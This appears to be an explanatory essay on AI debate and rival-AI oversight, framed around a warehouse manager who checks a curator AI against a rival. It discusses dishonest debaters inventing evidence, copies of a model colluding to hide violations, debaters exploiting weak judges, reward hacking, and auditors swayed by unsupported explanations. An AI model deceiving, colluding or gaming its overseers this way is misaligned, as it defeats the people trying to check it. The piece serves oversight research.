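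These experiments also needed the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who couldn't read the original could not detect this. In the warehouse, signed recordings and a commitment to the archive serve the same purpose.

### When the judge has the same evidence

Most of the gain from debate seems to come from evidence that the judge hasn't seen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks. On every task, judges did better with two opposing debaters than with one adviser who had been assigned an answer to defend. Compared with judging alone, debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. It helped a little or not at all on mathematics, logic and other tasks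 where everyone had the same information. The weakest judge did no better with debate than alone on either kind of task.

Judges who could read the article themselves did best, so a manager who has time to watch all the relevant footage should do that instead of using debate. If she doesn't have time, her situation is the kind in which debate has worked best, as long as she would recognise a violation when she saw one.

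Kenton and colleagues also studied advisers that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. A single adviser of this kind convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. A rival can therefore make overseers less likely to believe an honest curator.

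Later research has narrowed the conditions under which an opponent helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model had solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Nothing was hidden from the judge. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims. In the pairings without a gain, judges checked less once a critic had spoken and treated its objection as one more opinion.

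Elasky and colleagues found that later rounds of argument added nothing measurable to the critic's first statement. This suggests that a rival can provide most of its benefit by naming a file and a time for the manager to watch, such as recording 6,041 at 02:14. She should still let the curator answer once, because in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could challenge the other's claims.

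Human judges have continued to do better with debate than with a single adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19 and found that debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With one adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

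AI judges had mixed results in the same study. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. This weakens the case for letting a cheaper AI model judge the contest instead of the manager. But the debaters had no source text to quote from, so the study tests argument more than the selection of genuine evidence. Even the human judges finished not far above chance.

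Training AI systems through debate may also change how they behave. In a review of recent work, Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that models trained this way are less likely to earn a high score without doing the task properly than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's scores. They add that in another experiment, debaters trained against a weaker judge also learned to exploit its mistakes.

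### Opposed sides and a trusting reader

When a single sender chooses the evidence, withholding fails only if the reader is sceptical about what is missing. In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between senders can replace this scepticism. Suppose two fully informed parties have opposed interests and can prove everything they know. If the decision-maker is about to make a different choice from the one she would make with all the evidence, one party will prefer the fully informed choice and can show her the evidence that leads to it. She can therefore decide correctly even if she believes whatever she is shown. This works only if there is room to show all the decisive evidence, and a manager with a hundred places may not have enough.

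Cao and Sun examine a reader who uses an even simpler method. She averages the evidence she sees without considering how it was chosen. Two advocates each hold their own pool of evidence, and one wants her estimate to be high while the other wants it low.

In their example, each item has a value of 9 with probability 1/5 and a value of 4 with probability 4/5, so the true average is 5. The values could be risk scores for recordings. If one advocate shows 9s and the other shows the same number of 4s, the items the reader sees average 6.5, so letting both sides show the same amount of evidence misleads her.

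Cao and Sun propose that an institution divide the opportunities to show evidence before anyone knows what the evidence contains. Each recording gets its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds that recording. With 100 recordings on each side, the first advocate has about 20 scores of 9 to show and the second has about 80 scores of 4. The reader then sees 100 scores with the correct average of 5.

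In general, if the first advocate gets a share $r$ of the slots and the reader's estimate is $c$, the estimate settles where the two sides pull on it equally hard:

$$r\,\mathbf{E}\big[(X_1-c)^+\big]=(1-r)\,\mathbf{E}\big[(c-X_2)^+\big]$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are typical items from the two pools, and $(z)^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The first advocate shows only items above $c$, because an item below $c$ would lower the average, and the second shows only items below $c$. If the shares are equal and both pools are drawn from the same distribution, the solution is the true mean, because deviations above and below the mean cancel.

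The result requires large pools in which no single item has much weight. Nobody may split an item or submit it twice, and an advocate must not move an unused slot to a more favourable item. If advocates can move slots, the first fills all its space with 9s, the second fills its space with 4s, and the estimate returns to 6.5. When the two pools come from different distributions, equal shares can mislead the reader, and the right split may depend on what the reader is trying to find out.

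The theorem fits the warehouse only loosely, because the curator and the rival there share one archive. The manager could divide 200 randomly chosen recordings between them and let each decide which of its own to show. In the example, she would watch about 100. But if she watched 100 random recordings without any advocates, their average would also be close to 5. The scheme is more useful to a reader who can't draw her own sample, such as when two companies own the evidence. It also corrects only an average, so it wouldn't tell the manager whether one serious violation took place.

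### Opponents that might cooperate

If the rival and the curator are copies of one model, the manager may wonder why one would expose the other. Irving and colleagues make their game zero-sum, so anything that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. They argue that playing many games doesn't change the best strategy, because the two players can't both gain.

This reasoning applies to the score that developers assign, but a trained system may pursue something else. Two copies might both prefer that people trust systems like them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated even though OpenAI had meant each to work alone. Copies might cooperate without communicating, because each could expect the other to reason as it does. The debate experiments can't settle whether copies would cooperate, since the researchers gave both sides the goal of winning.

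A rival system can have private aims even if it doesn't collude with the first. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater that correctly proves a bridge unsafe can still choose its evidence to hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

The manager can best address the worry about collusion by testing for it. Suppose she stages 20 violations that the rival can't tell from real ones. A rival that suppresses half of what it finds would report all 20 less than once in a million tries. One that suppresses a tenth would still pass 12% of the time, so the test detects heavy collusion better than light collusion. She can also reward the rival only for violations she has confirmed. And she can use rivals from different developers, so that a violation stays hidden only if all of them suppress it.

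### Mistakes that AI reviewers share

Rival AI systems that truly compete may still overlook the same things. The evidence comes from AI models that grade answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three language models repeated 82 of 83 errors that another kind of AI judge had made confidently. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten panels of three small models, and the best panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

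*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how closely the errors of AI judges match. Within panels built from one model, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on one set of tests. By a standard formula, the average vote of $n$ judges with error correlation $\rho$ is about as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

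independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth about 1.04 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either.

Shared errors matter less for a rival than for a panel of graders, because a grader has to be right about every answer while a rival needs to find only one violation. If the rival fails to recognise 90% of the 500 violations in the archive, it still has 50 to show. The curator also can't deliberately hide what it doesn't recognise, so violations that both systems overlook may turn up in the curator's own selection. The danger is that all the violations are of a single kind that neither system recognises, such as lifting a new type of unsafe load. The manager then needs a person or a different kind of sensor, because another language model might well make the same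 mistake.

### A record too large to search

The stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation averaged 2 million tokens each, together they were as long as about 370,000 of those stories. A curator that made the record may remember where the parts unfavorable to it are, while the rival has to search for them. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question how well their results carry over to much more evidence.

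But a rival that can't read everything can search at random, which the curator can't steer. Suppose the archive's 10,000 recordings include 10 violations and the rival can examine 3,000 recordings. If it recognises violations when it sees them, it has about a 97% chance of finding at least one, compared with 10% for the manager, who reviews only 100. If there is only one violation, the rival's chance is 30%, so it could miss a single disastrous act.

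Size is also a problem when the two systems dispute a long argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. A debater with the wrong answer makes a long, complicated argument, and the honest debater has no short, simple rebuttal. For example, the curator might defend its safety record with a 300-step risk calculation that has one wrong step. The rival may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error.

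*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial answer. One side breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it can express doubt without pinpointing the flaw. The paper also recommends having one side propose a solution and the other look for faults, much as the curator and the rival do here. A manager can avoid some of the difficulty by asking questions that one recording can settle, such as whether a forklift entered the walkway on Tuesday, rather than whether the site is safer than it was last year.

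### Reviewers swayed by an explanation

An AI model judging the contest may accept the curator's account even when the evidence doesn't support it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found their analysis agents too credulous, and a small experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* suggests how this can happen. In 150 borderline cases, one AI system defended a decision that its evidence didn't quite support, and another audited it. The auditor often noticed the gap at once, but in 12% of cases it changed its verdict to compliant after receiving the first system's explanation, which added no new evidence.

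None of the 25 auditors that heard no explanation wrongly approved a decision. This comparison group is small, and a true error rate of 12% would still produce no errors in 25 cases about 4% of the time. Reminding auditors to stay independent and rely on evidence cut the observed error rate from 12% to 4%.

Discussion among several AI judges may not help. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges deliberate, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. People did better with a weighted vote, which raised their accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

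Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor that has objected to missing evidence should not be allowed to approve the decision until it gets that evidence, or withdraws the requirement and explains why. The post concedes that this rule is very strict, since a better analysis of the same facts can justify changing a verdict. The rule is easier to apply to recordings. If the rival shows a forklift in the walkway and the curator replies that it was a drill, the judge can ask for the drill schedule and leave the objection standing until the curator produces it.
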